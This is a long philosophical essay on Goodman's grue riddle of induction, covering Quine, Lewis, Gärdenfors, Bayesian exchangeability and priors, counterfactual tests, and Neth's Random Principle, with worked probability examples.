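Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that nobody could learn from experience without a prior tendency to find some things more alike than others. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, the animal will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse seems more like the circle to it. Without some prior "spacing of qualities", every stimulus would be equally like and unlike every other, and no habit could form. This fills the gap that Goodman had found in Hume's account of habit. For Quine, kinds are groups of similar things, and people project "green" because green things seem alike to them.

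It is hard to explain why an inborn sense of similarity should help us make predictions about emeralds. Massimi (2012), in *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism*, quotes Quine asking why predictions based on a "scientifically unjustified similarity standard" should do better than tossing a coin. Quine's answer was natural selection. Animals that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die before they could reproduce. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that the sense of similarity changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards that depend on theory. He thought colour mattered much more to human perception than to physics.

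Goodman rejected this explanation. As Dorst reports, he pointed out that "green" and "grue" have been equally useful so far. They will differ only after *t*, so selection before *t* cannot have favored either. He also argued that an inborn tendency to pick out certain classes would have to respond to some feature of those classes. If such a feature existed, philosophers could use it to define projectibility without appealing to the tendency.

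Goodman's point about timing is partly right, but natural selection acts on bodies, not predicates. An animal that responded to light from green leaves before *t* and from blue leaves afterwards would need some kind of clock set to *t*. The clock would take energy to build and bring no benefit until *t*, so selection would tend to remove it. This may explain why no animals see grue, but it does not show that such animals would be worse off after *t* if emeralds were grue.

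Countless possible switch dates have already passed, and any ancestor who expected a change on one of them was wrong. This is good evidence about those dates, but extending it to *t* requires another induction. Quine did not mind this circularity, because he wanted to explain, with the help of the sciences, how creatures like us come to predict as well as we do. He was not trying to defend induction to someone who doubted all of it.

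A learner can use an inborn sense of similarity without knowing which properties matter, because its eyes and brain already respond to some properties and not others. This makes Quine's account easier to apply than Goodman's, which requires a survey of past usage. But a learner can test whether its sense of similarity is a good one only by making predictions. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), placed Quine's problem among those that successful AI must evade rather than solve. An engineer could evade it by building a similarity measure into the machine, but would still have to choose the measure. The human one is not the only option, since neural networks use features of images that people cannot see.

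Quine may not have thought the world itself is divided into kinds. Hubálek (2025) quotes him as saying that relative similarity is objective but natural kinds are not. Goodman went further, preferring to speak of "relevant" kinds, which may be traditional or devised for a new purpose (quoted in Hacking 2007, *Natural Kinds*).

By contrast, the philosopher Richard Boyd held that a kind is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. On this view, inductions about emeralds succeed because "emerald" matches part of the world's causal structure. Massimi objects that several causal structures may be compatible with one set of observed properties. In the riddle's case, one of those structures might make every emerald turn blue at *t*. Boyd's account explains why inductions succeed when they do, but a learner who has seen only the properties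 cannot use it to choose between mechanisms whose effects differ only after *t*.

### Natural properties

The best-known view on which the world supplies the distinction comes from the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001). In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so merely sharing properties cannot make them alike. Lewis concluded that a small minority of properties are special, and he called them **natural**. In his view, things that share natural properties really resemble each other, and these are the properties that give things their causal powers.

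Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis thought physics aims to list the most natural properties, such as electric charge, and doubted that colours were among them. But green is much more natural than grue, because being grue does not make all grue things alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives similar pairs, such as "being electrically charged" and "being electrically charged but not part of a fish".

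Lewis used naturalness to answer Dorst's question of which class people mean by "green". Among the interpretations that fit everything a speaker has said and done, the best one assigns the more natural properties. So a speaker who has done nothing to suggest otherwise means green rather than grue, and plus rather than quus. Adding large numbers is a way of going on as before, whereas "quadding" is "worse by a disjunction". A speaker can mean quus, but has to do something to bring it about.

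This account describes what people believe, but does not show that the belief is reasonable or true. Lewis held that we should interpret people as biased towards green because doing so is part of interpreting them well. He did not offer this as evidence about emeralds. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes a view of induction that would connect what people believe with what is reasonable to believe, and finds it plausible. On this view, someone who has seen many Fs that are G may expect other Fs to be G if F is a natural property of the right kind and they have no evidence against projecting it. They do not first need evidence that F is projectible.

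This view avoids one of Titelbaum's difficulties, because the learner does not have to discover which properties are natural before making predictions. But it makes rationality depend on a fact that the learner may be unable to check. The person who projects "green" and the person who projects "grue" may have the same evidence and be equally confident, yet only one of them is rational, and the theory gives them no way to find out which. Even a reliable list of natural properties would not settle what happens at *t*, because blue is about as natural as green, and an emerald could change from one to the other.

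Unnaturalness by itself probably doesn't make a property unfit to project either, since under random sampling a learner can reliably project even a gerrymandered property. Some philosophers think that Lewis's wider system could do without the most natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to revise his accounts of counterfactuals, reference and other topics so that they don't rely on these properties.

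### Concepts as convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors tried to define natural properties precisely without settling how the world is divided. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) he represents qualities as points in a space, with qualities that seem more alike closer together. The dimensions of colour space are hue (which runs in a circle), saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property is a **convex** region, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. Green qualifies because any shade between two greens is also green.

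Grue is not a region of colour space, because two things of exactly the same shade of green can differ in whether they are grue, depending on whether somebody examined them before *t*. The shades that a grue thing might have are the greens and blues together. These are adjacent and may well form a convex region, and many languages have a single word for both. But this region represents "green or blue", which is a harmless predicate, since someone who projects it expects only that the next emerald will be one or the other.

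To represent grue, we need a time axis as well as a hue axis. Hue is an angle, with green from 90 up to 180 degrees and blue from 180 to 270, and time is the date when someone first examines the object. We can then consider two grue emeralds and the point halfway between them.

| | Hue | First examined | Colour | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald 1 | 120° | 10 years before *t* | green | yes |
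| Emerald 2 | 200° | 30 years after *t* | blue | yes |
| Halfway point | 160° | 10 years after *t* | green | no |

The halfway point is not grue, so grue is not convex. Green is convex in the same space because it covers the hues from 90 to 180 degrees at every date, forming a straight strip.

A grue speaker can reverse this result by measuring "grue-hue", which equals ordinary hue for things examined before *t* and 360 degrees minus ordinary hue for everything else. Emerald 1 then has a grue-hue of 120 and Emerald 2 has one of 160. The point halfway between them falls ten years after *t* and has a grue-hue of 140. Its ordinary hue is 220, so it is blue and therefore grue. In this space grue is the straight strip and green is the broken one. Convexity depends on which points lie between which others, and the two speakers disagree about that.

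Gärdenfors accepted that a property is natural only relative to a space. His space represents people's sense of how similar things are, and like Quine he appealed to evolution to explain why that sense is useful. The test therefore depends on the sense of similarity and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

Even in the ordinary space, convexity does not exclude every gruesome predicate once time is a dimension. For example, a strip that covers the hues from 90 to 180 degrees at *t* and moves up by one degree each year is slanted but still convex. If all the emeralds examined in the last twenty years had a hue of 140 degrees, they all fall inside the strip. Ninety years after *t*, the strip covers exactly the blues, so anyone who projected it would expect emeralds to be blue by then.

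Gärdenfors also required a natural property to lie within a single domain, which is a set of dimensions where anything with a value on one must have a value on the others. Hue and brightness belong to the same domain because nothing can have a hue without a brightness. Colour and time are separate domains because you can describe a thing's colour completely without giving a date. The requirement therefore excludes both grue and the slanted strip, which mix colour and time. A learner with such a space built in can apply both conditions by calculation, without any further knowledge of which properties matter. But it will need more than natural properties to predict the colour of a banana, which depends on how long the banana has been ripening.

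## What a Bayesian learner must assume before the first observation

A learner does not have to sort predicates into good and bad before it starts. It can consider every hypothesis, gruesome ones included, and give each a probability that it revises as evidence comes in. Philosophers call such a learner Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, whose theorem gives the rule for revision:

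P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, and P(E | H) is its likelihood. P(E) is the probability the learner assigned to the evidence E before seeing it. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of H after the learner has seen E.

### The tie before *t*

Let E be the report that every emerald examined before *t* was green. As in the nine-to-one example, E has a likelihood of 1 under both the green and the grue hypothesis, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. No other report about those emeralds' colours would separate the hypotheses either. A single blue emerald would refute both. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference* (1994), concludes that any difference between the posteriors must come from the priors. Suppose a learner starts with probabilities of 0.3 for green, 0.01 for grue and 0.4 for E. Dividing the first two by 0.4 gives posteriors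 of 0.75 and 0.025.

On these figures, observing the green emeralds makes the grue hypothesis two and a half times as probable as it was. Goodman held that its instances do not confirm it, which is wrong if "confirm" means "raise the probability of". The green hypothesis gains more probability, 0.45 against 0.015, but only because its prior probability was higher.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach wrote in their textbook on Bayesian reasoning that grue hypotheses must "for some reason" have lower priors, but it is hard to say what that reason is. Without one, a low prior for grue can look like what the philosopher Branden Fitelson called "some sort of 'a priori' prejudice", a phrase Neth quotes in *Random Emeralds*.

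So far the hypotheses have been about all emeralds. Sober shows that predicting the next one is a separate problem. Suppose someone fills an urn with a thousand balls, choosing red or green for each by tossing a fair coin. We draw 250 balls without putting any back, and all are green. The hypothesis that all thousand are green is now far more probable than it was, because it has survived 250 chances to fail. But the next ball still has a one-half chance of being green, since the colour of one ball has no bearing on the colour of another. (In Sober's own version each ball goes back into the urn, and he gives the same answer. That isn't quite right, because a ball we have already seen may come up again, which raises the chance to about 0.6.)

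A learner can therefore use past emeralds to predict the next one's colour only if they already treat the emeralds' colours as connected. Sober's example is the belief that emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour. Even this belief may not make green the better bet, since someone who began almost certain that emeralds are blue might raise their probability for green from 0.05 to 0.3 and still expect blue. *A Phenomenological Approach to the Bayesian Grue Problem* adds that the reasons for thinking emeralds are collectively green are equally good reasons for thinking they are collectively grue.

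### Three ways to be impartial

A learner might try to avoid prejudice by treating all possibilities alike. In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth tests this idea on the smallest case that allows learning, two emeralds that are each green (G) or blue (B). The possible sequences are GG, GB, BG and BB. If the switch comes between the two observations, an emerald is grue when it is observed first and green or observed second and blue, and bleen otherwise. GB then contains two grue emeralds, BG contains two bleen ones, and GG and BB contain one of each.

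A learner could give equal probability to each of the four sequences. It could instead give equal probability to there being zero, one or two green emeralds, and divide the probability of one green emerald between GB and BG. Or it could give equal probability to there being zero, one or two grue emeralds, and divide the probability of one grue emerald between GG and BB.

| What gets equal weight | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green, if the first is green |
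|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column is the probability of GG divided by the combined probability of GG and GB. Before any observation, all three learners give the second emerald a one-half chance of being green. After seeing one green emerald, the learner who weighted sequences equally has learnt nothing about the second, the one who counted greens expects another green, and the one who counted grues expects a blue.

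None of the three priors favours green over blue at the start, and each treats some set of alternatives alike. They differ in how they group the sequences, and a learner cannot choose a grouping just by being impartial. Neth finds something "a bit alien" in this picture, because a Bayesian's prior already contains her response to every possible observation, so she does not make up her mind after seeing the evidence.

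### Exchangeability

Bayes and Carnap both favoured a prior that gives equal weight to each possible number of greens. Part of its appeal is that it ignores order. A prior is **exchangeable** if it gives the same probability to every ordering of the same outcomes, so that GGB, GBG and BGG are equally probable.

With two emeralds, this condition does not exclude the gruesome prior, which gives GB and BG a probability of 1/3 each. Neth points out that this prior is sensible for someone who is drawing both emeralds from an urn and is two-thirds confident that it holds one of each colour.

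The difference appears with three emeralds. If the switch comes after the first, a grue emerald is green if observed first and blue if observed second or third. A prior that gives equal weight to each possible number of grue emeralds, from zero to three, assigns each number a probability of 1/4, split equally among the sequences with that number.

| Number of grue emeralds | Sequences | Probability of each sequence |
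|---|---|---|
| 3 | GBB | 1/4 |
| 2 | GGB, GBG, BBB | 1/12 |
| 1 | GGG, BGB, BBG | 1/12 |
| 0 | BGG | 1/4 |

The prior gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG a probability of 1/12. It is therefore not exchangeable, since both sequences contain one green emerald and two blue ones. Under any exchangeable prior, GBB, BGB and BBG have the same probability, so each can have at most 1/3.

This looks like the reason that Howson and Urbach left unstated, but a grue speaker can give a parallel one. Such a speaker records each emerald as grue or bleen and requires the same probability for every ordering of the same grues and bleens. GGB, GBG and BBB each contain two grue emeralds, so they must be equally probable. The gruesome prior meets this requirement, but a prior that puts equal weight on each possible number of greens does not, because it gives BBB 1/4 and GBG only 1/12. The prior that gives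 every sequence the same probability is exchangeable in both senses. Neth calls it the "Hume point" because a learner who starts there never learns anything.

What a learner expects in the long run depends on whether its prior is exchangeable for green or for grue. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of observations could go on forever, a learner with an exchangeable prior predicts as if each observation were decided by tossing the same coin, whose bias it does not know. If the prior is exchangeable for green, the learner is certain that the proportion of green emeralds will settle down and that its own predictions will approach that proportion. Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, concludes that someone whose beliefs are exchangeable "cannot be an inductive skeptic". But a learner whose prior is exchangeable for grue is just as certain that the proportion of grue emeralds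 will settle down.

Two such learners can disagree sharply even if both use Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats all possible proportions as equally likely at the start, and it gives an outcome that has occurred *p* times in *n* trials a probability of (*p* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. After a thousand green emeralds, with *t* about to arrive, a learner that counts greens gives the next emerald a 1001/1002 chance of being green. A learner that counts grues gives it the same chance of being blue. If the emeralds stay green, the second learner must see more than a thousand bleen ones before it thinks the next is more likely to be green than blue. It can therefore recover from its prior, but slowly, and a similar learner with a later switch date would begin its run of errors only after that date.

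Exchangeability for green does not guarantee sensible learning either. A learner who is certain from the start that all emeralds are green has an exchangeable prior, and so does one at the Hume point. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson and later Carnap therefore added further assumptions, which Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, sets out. Every finite sequence must have some probability, and the chance of a given colour on the next trial must depend only on how often that colour has occurred and on the number of trials. If there are at least three possible colours and the trials are not independent, the chance that the next emerald is green must then have this form:

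(number of greens so far + *a*) / (number of trials so far + *s*)

Here *a* is the learner's starting weight for green, and *s* is the sum of its starting weights for all the colours. With three colours and a weight of 1 for each, ten green emeralds in a row raise the chance that the next emerald is green from 1/3 to 11/13. With a weight of 10 for each, they raise it only to 1/2. The assumptions don't fix the weights, so two learners who share every assumption can still learn at very different speeds.

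### Patterns in the order

A learner who ignores order cannot learn a pattern in the order. Suppose the emeralds alternate between green and blue, GBGBGB. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is green at (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 1/2, and still does after a hundred more pairs. Every exchangeable prior ignores order, so it must make the same prediction after GBGBGB as after GGGBBB. Most people would come to expect the pattern to continue, as they would with Hempel's machine, where every third ball was red.

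The usual repair lets each prediction depend on the outcome just before it. A process in which the chances depend only on the previous outcome is called a Markov chain. The matching condition on priors, **Markov exchangeability**, gives two sequences the same probability if they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as green to blue. GGBGBB and GBBGGB must therefore be equally probable, because both start with green and contain one step from green to green, two from green to blue, one from blue to green and one from blue to blue. GBGBGB and GGGBBB may have different probabilities, because their step counts differ.

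Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved the counterpart of de Finetti's result. For processes that keep returning to their starting state, a prior meets the condition exactly when the learner behaves as if a Markov chain with unknown chances produced the sequence.

A simple learner of this kind applies Laplace's rule separately to what follows green and what follows blue. The sequence GBGBGB ends in blue, and both earlier blue emeralds were followed by green ones, so the chance that the next emerald is green is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4. After ten alternating pairs it is 10/11. But this learner fails on Hempel's machine, where a non-red ball is followed about equally often by a red ball and by another non-red one. To detect that pattern, a learner has to remember the last two balls, and it has to remember more for longer cycles.

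Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, argues that a reasonable prior should not have even this weaker symmetry, but should be a mixture that gives some probability to chance processes, Markov chains and definite patterns such as strict alternation. A small prior probability is enough for a learner to come to favour such a pattern. Suppose a learner gives strict alternation, starting with green, a probability of one in a thousand and gives the rest to a coin whose possible biases are all equally probable. Twenty emeralds that alternate in this way have a likelihood of 1 under the pattern and about 1 in 3.9 million under the coin. The odds then move from 999 to 1 against the pattern to about 3,900 to 1 in its favour.

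The mixture also includes grue, since "green until *t*, then blue" is a definite pattern. Alternation becomes more probable by correctly predicting a sequence of twenty emeralds that was improbable under the coin hypothesis. Each green emerald before *t* likewise raises the probability of the grue pattern relative to the coin hypothesis, but not relative to "always green", because both patterns predict green until then. A learner who gives up exchangeability to allow for patterns must therefore decide how much prior probability to give each one. Schwarz would give simpler patterns more, which requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on a choice between green and grue.

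### Whether any prior is the right one

In his early work, Carnap treated exchangeability as a requirement of reason, on the grounds that a learner with no evidence about the order of the outcomes should treat all orders alike. This argument is weak against grue, because a learner with no evidence about the order of grue and bleen emeralds could use it to conclude that grue and bleen are exchangeable. For most priors, that conclusion is incompatible with exchangeability for green and blue.

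De Finetti thought that exchangeability was a personal judgement, based on beliefs about the situation rather than on ignorance. As Huttegger explains, this makes the justification of an inductive rule relative to the learner's judgements. A person who judges the order of the emeralds irrelevant, and who accepts the other assumptions behind Laplace's rule, would be inconsistent not to use the rule, but nothing obliges anyone to judge the order irrelevant.

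Skyrms accepts that your probabilities, and what you count as repeating the same experiment, "are up to you", and that two people may differ about both. Each can doubt the other's predictions, but neither can consistently doubt their own. On this view, which Neth's *Gruesome predictions* also traces to an earlier paper by Skyrms, a person with a gruesome prior makes no mistake in reasoning, and nothing objective favors an ordinary prior over theirs. The position is coherent and explains why no one has found an argument from shared premises that would persuade a grue speaker. Its drawback is that "green is better supported than grue" becomes a statement about the person who says it.

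Sober objects to subjective priors because reporting that one finds green more plausible does not show that it is. He also objects to objective priors. He can make sense of an objective probability for a hypothesis only if some chance process, such as drawing slips of paper from an urn, could have made it true, and no such process made the laws of nature true. He thinks people prefer green because they hold substantive theories about the world, such as the one about microstructure. These theories go beyond past observations, and Sober thinks it is a mistake to look for a solution that does without them.

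*A Phenomenological Approach* replies that Sober overlooks the possibility that priors are degrees of belief subject to a norm about what a person ought to believe. If a true norm requires a higher prior for green, then green has a real advantage. The paper proposes that we should project past experiences instead of past predicates, because many predicates fit the emeralds seen so far, but those emeralds have looked only one way. This probably just moves the problem from predicates to experiences, since we can describe experiences in grue-like terms too. Let a look be "grue-ish" if it is the green look before *t* or the blue look afterwards. Every emerald so far has had a grue-ish look, and someone who projects that will expect emeralds to look blue after *t*.

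An objectivist therefore has to add a reason for grouping possibilities by colour that a grue speaker could not equally use for grouping them by grue. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* uses the idea that some facts are explanatorily prior to others to choose between rival ways of being impartial. This helps with grue only if the order of explanation does not depend on our vocabulary. Neth's *Random Emeralds* instead derives exchangeability for green from random sampling and the assumption that an emerald's colour gives no information about when we will observe it. A grue speaker can reject that assumption without contradiction, but only by making a claim about emeralds themselves, namely that their colour is connected to when we observe them.

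## Random sampling and properties that do not depend on being observed

One popular answer to the riddle starts from the fact that a green emerald examined before *t* would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but would not have been grue. Philosophers have tried in several ways to turn this difference into a reason for projecting "green".

### What would have happened otherwise

Frank Jackson gave the best-known version of this answer in 1975. He argued that people should not project a property from a sample to other things if they know that the sampled things would have lacked the property without some further feature that the other things do not have. The rule also rules out bad inferences with ordinary predicates. Every lobster a diner has seen may be red, but only because it had been boiled, so the diner should not conclude that lobsters in the sea are red.

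Jackson required the learner to know what would have happened. Later writers required less, with consequences that Warren (2021) explains in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*. Samir Okasha requires only that learners believe the emeralds would still have been green. A person who believes they would still have been grue may then project "grue" with as much justification as we have for projecting "green". Peter Godfrey-Smith requires that the claim be true, regardless of who believes it. At most one of the two people then meets the condition, but they cannot use the condition to tell which one.

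"Emerose" is a harder case for Jackson's rule. An emerald examined before *t* is an emerose, and it would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so the rule allows the conclusion that all emeroses are green, including the roses. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added that the things in the sample must also be ones that would still have belonged to the group under study if nobody had examined them. This blocks the inference, because an emerald that nobody examines before *t* is not an emerose. Godfrey-Smith then redefined the word to apply to all emeralds and to roses that nobody examines before *t*. An emerald is an emerose in this sense whether or not anyone examines it, so the added condition no longer blocks the inference.

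A list can also defeat the counterfactual test. Suppose every emerald has a unique mass, and someone weighs the thousand in the sample. Call an emerald "listed" if its mass is one of those thousand. Every emerald in the sample is listed or blue, and would have been even if nobody had examined it. But none of the other emeralds is listed, so anyone who projects "listed or blue" to the rest must expect them all to be blue. Thorn and Schurz (2024) use predicates like this in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* to argue that no counterfactual condition is enough by itself.

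A grue speaker can also assert the opposite counterfactual, that an examined emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. On one of the two readings Warren distinguishes, the speaker means what we mean by "would have been" and disagrees with us about the world, because the speaker thinks a stone's colour depends on whether anyone has examined it. Physics and chemistry give us reasons to deny that. Growing up with "grue" and "bleen" does not commit anyone to this belief, and a grue speaker who accepts our physics will also accept our claim about the unexamined emerald once we translate it.

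Christopher Dorst imagines a speaker who agrees with us about all the actual facts but judges similarity differently. On the usual theory, "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible situations most like ours in which A happens. Dorst's speaker thinks a situation where the unexamined emerald is blue is more like ours than one where it is green. Warren replies that this speaker no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", and that talking this way leads to bad predictions, as it would have at every switch date so far.

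Those failures do not refute a hypothesis with a future date, so Warren's appeal to physics is the stronger reply. He argues that the appeal is not circular, because people accept the physics as the best explanation of a wide range of observations. But a theory that predicts a change at *t* fits those observations too, so the reply still needs a reason why that theory is a worse explanation.

### Fair samples and independent evidence

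The counterfactual answers belong to a wider strategy of treating grue as a breach of the ordinary rules of sampling. A large sample is a good guide to a population only if the way people gathered it did not affect what they found. The strategy has four main conditions.

- Drawing and inspecting things must not change which things are in the group or which of them have the property. "Grue" fails, because whether a green stone is grue depends on when somebody inspects it.
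- The method must be able to reach every member of the group. A collector who searches only in North America will find that every emerald in the sample is in North America, but cannot conclude that all emeralds are.
- Nothing else the learner knows should suggest that the sample differs from the rest.
- The evidence that things in the sample have the property must not rest on a predicate that the learner already knows to be unfit to project. This excludes "listed or blue", because the learner knows that no emerald outside the sample is listed.

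Wolfgang Freitag developed an earlier form of the last condition. We find out that an emerald is grue partly by learning that someone examined it before *t*, and we know this is not true of the emeralds we want to predict. Thorn and Schurz object that a person can learn things in a different order. They imagine Tamara, who doesn't know the date and whose only instrument detects whether a thing is grue. Every emerald in her sample registers as grue. She then learns that *t* has just arrived and works out that all of them are green. Her belief that they are green depends on the date, while her belief that they are grue does not, so under Freitag's condition she should project "grue". Thorn and Schurz think she should project "green", as she would if she had seen the colour directly.

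A related test rejects hypotheses that make arbitrary predictions. A hypothesis makes an arbitrary prediction if it entails "P if and only if Q" without settling whether P and Q are true, and the learner's evidence for P is independent of the evidence for Q. "All emeralds are grue" entails that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before *t*. We learn the first by looking at a stone and the second by checking the date, so the prediction is arbitrary. "All emeralds are green" entails that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is one examined before *t*. This prediction is not arbitrary, because our evidence that a stone is grue already includes the date. For Tamara, the two verdicts are reversed. Tests of this kind therefore depend on how a learner got its evidence, which seems the wrong basis for predicting the next emerald.

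### The Random Principle

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth makes independence a condition on the learner's prior. He suggests that the riddle is disturbing because it seems to arise even when conditions for induction are as good as they could be. Nobody would be puzzled by failing to predict the colour of emeralds supplied by a dealer who also takes bets on their colour, or of emeralds from a mine where the green ones are lighter than the blue ones and lie closer to the surface. Neth therefore asks what a learner should believe when nothing like this is going on.

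Suppose there are *n* emeralds, each green or blue, and we observe all of them one at a time. A possible state of the world specifies which emeralds are green and the order in which we observe them. With two emeralds, there are four ways to assign the colours and two orders, so there are eight possible states. Neth's argument has two premises.

- **Random sampling.** Every order of the emeralds has the same probability. There are *n*! orders, where *n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, so each has probability 1/*n*!.
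- **Green is observation-independent.** The probability of any assignment of colours together with any order is the product of their separate probabilities. Learning which emeralds are green therefore tells us nothing about when we will observe them.

Both premises concern the learner's degrees of belief. Neth proves, mostly by counting, that together they imply the prior is exchangeable for green. The same result holds for any observation-independent property, and Neth calls this general version the Random Principle.

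1. Suppose that *k* particular emeralds are green. By the second premise, this leaves all *n*! orders equally probable.
2. Choose any sequence of colours with *k* greens in it. The green emeralds can fill the green places in *k*! ways, and the blue ones can fill the blue places in (*n* − *k*)! ways. So *k*!(*n* − *k*)! orders produce this sequence.
3. Its probability is therefore *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/*n*!, whichever sequence with *k* greens we chose.
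4. We do not know which emeralds are green, so we average over the possibilities. Sequences with the same number of greens had equal probabilities in every case, so their averages are equal too.

For example, if two of four emeralds are green, each of the six possible colour sequences comes from 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 orders and has probability 1/6.

### How improbable grue becomes

The fraction in step 3 equals 1/(*n* choose *k*), where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of *n*. Now take the grue hypothesis that the first *k* emeralds we observe are green and the rest are blue. It picks out just one of the (*n* choose *k*) sequences with *k* greens, and under an exchangeable prior they all share the probability of "exactly *k* are green" equally. Therefore:

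P(first *k* green, rest blue) = P(exactly *k* green) / (*n* choose *k*) ≤ 1/(*n* choose *k*)

The table gives this upper limit for a switch after the fifth emerald.

| Emeralds observed in all | Sequences with five greens | Highest possible prior for grue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 1/252 |
| 20 | 15,504 | 1/15,504 |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1/2,118,760 |

"All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because *n* green emeralds can produce only one sequence of colors. A learner can therefore be certain of it and still have an exchangeable prior.

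The limit is strict when there are many emeralds of each colour, but if the switch comes after the forty-ninth of fifty emeralds, grue can have a prior as high as 1/50. A low prior for grue also does not guarantee that the learner will predict green. Suppose a learner knows that exactly five of ten emeralds are green. Its prior for the grue sequence is 1/252, but after seeing five greens it will be certain, correctly, that the rest are blue. To project "green", the learner must also have given a reasonable probability to all ten being green. If it treats every number of greens from zero to ten as equally probable, "all green" starts 252 times as probable as the grue sequence and remains so through the first five emeralds.

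### The same argument in grue terms

A grue speaker can make the same argument. If we record each emerald as grue or bleen, "all emeralds are green" becomes one particular sequence, with *k* grue emeralds followed by bleen ones. If the prior is exchangeable for grue, the same counting shows that "all emeralds are green" has a probability of at most 1/(*n* choose *k*), but it puts no such limit on "all emeralds are grue".

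Neth replies that random sampling supports only the original argument. The first premise is only about the emeralds and their order, so both speakers can accept it. Suppose there are two emeralds, *a* and *b*, and the switch comes after the first observation. A learner is certain that the emeralds are the same color but thinks they are more likely to be blue.

| Colours | Probability | The same sequence in grue terms |
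|---|---|---|
| both green | 0.4 | grue, then bleen |
| both blue | 0.6 | bleen, then grue |

Exchangeability for grue would require these two probabilities to be equal. But a learner can sample at random and still think blue emeralds are more common, so random sampling does not make the prior exchangeable for grue.

The copied argument fails at the second premise. Suppose the learner learns that *a* is grue. Either *a* came first and is green, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or it came second and is blue, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The probability that *a* came second therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Learning that *a* is green would have left it at 0.5. So for this learner green is observation-independent and grue is not. The test compares probabilities, so its result is the same whether "green" or "grue" is the basic word.

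The learner does not have to favour one colour for this to happen. Suppose two of four emeralds are green, any two are equally likely to be the green ones, and the switch again comes after the first. Each place in the order then has a one-half chance of holding a grue emerald. But if the first emerald is green, three of the four are grue, and if it is blue, only one is, and that one comes later. Someone who learns that exactly one emerald is grue therefore knows that it did not come first. This is why the second premise has to cover all the emeralds together. (Neth's own version fixes in advance which two are green. In that case the position of a given emerald does settle whether it is grue.)

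A learner also cannot be fair to both vocabularies by making its prior exchangeable for green and for grue. If we swap the colours of two emeralds, one on each side of the switch, and then swap which is grue and which is bleen, each emerald ends up with the opposite of its original colour. A prior that is exchangeable in both senses must give the new sequence the same probability as the old one, so the probability of a sequence can depend only on whether its number of greens is odd or even. Every emerald except the last is then like a fair coin toss, and the learner cannot project anything until one emerald remains.

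A sceptic can still reject either premise. Rejecting random sampling means giving up the claim that the riddle arises in the best conditions for induction. The sceptic can instead say that grue is observation-independent and green is not. In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth gives the extreme example of a learner who is certain, before seeing any emeralds, that the first will be green and the second blue. If the draw is random, this learner believes that whichever emerald comes first will be the green one. Neth compares this belief to believing in magic, and points out that a person can speak of grue and bleen all their life without holding it.

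This improves on giving grue a low prior outright, because it derives the low prior from a belief that most people already hold about emeralds. But Neth leaves open what justifies the belief that colours are independent of observation, and allows that it may have no objective grounds. Observations made before *t* cannot provide such grounds, since they include no emerald first examined after *t*. Zinke (2024), in *Preservation of independence and Goodman's riddle*, reaches a Bayesian solution from a principle related to Neth's, that induction must preserve the probabilistic independence of statements of evidence.

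### Projecting a gerrymandered property

The Random Principle does not require a property to be natural. Thorn and Schurz used computer simulations to measure how accurately one could project a property whose bearers have nothing else in common. They took 10,000 objects, gave a property G to some of them at random, and drew a random sample of 100. They then compared the proportion of objects with G in the sample and in the whole population, repeating this a million times for each possible proportion. The average gap was zero when all or none of the objects had G, and largest, at just under 0.04, when half of them did. Thorn and Schurz point out that the result would hold even if the objects with G were chosen to be as different from one another as possible, as long as the sample was drawn independently of that choice.

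They also tested a counterpart of grue. An object has G* if it has G and is in the sample, or lacks G and is outside it. If all 10,000 objects have G, then everything in the sample has G*, but only 1 per cent of the population does, so the gap between the sample and population proportions is 0.99. If 80 per cent have G, about 80 per cent of the sample has G*, but only about 21 per cent of the population does. Projecting G* from the sample to the population works only when roughly half the objects have G.

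Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that they could have programmed the reverse, fixing which objects have G* before drawing the sample, so that people could reliably project G* but not G. To rule this out for real emeralds, they assume that drawing a different sample would not have changed any object's intrinsic properties, those that depend only on the object and its parts. They argue that green is intrinsic according to science and common sense, and that a grue speaker who disagrees is mistaken about a matter of fact. Their assumption about sampling plays the same role as Neth's second premise and needs the same kind of support.

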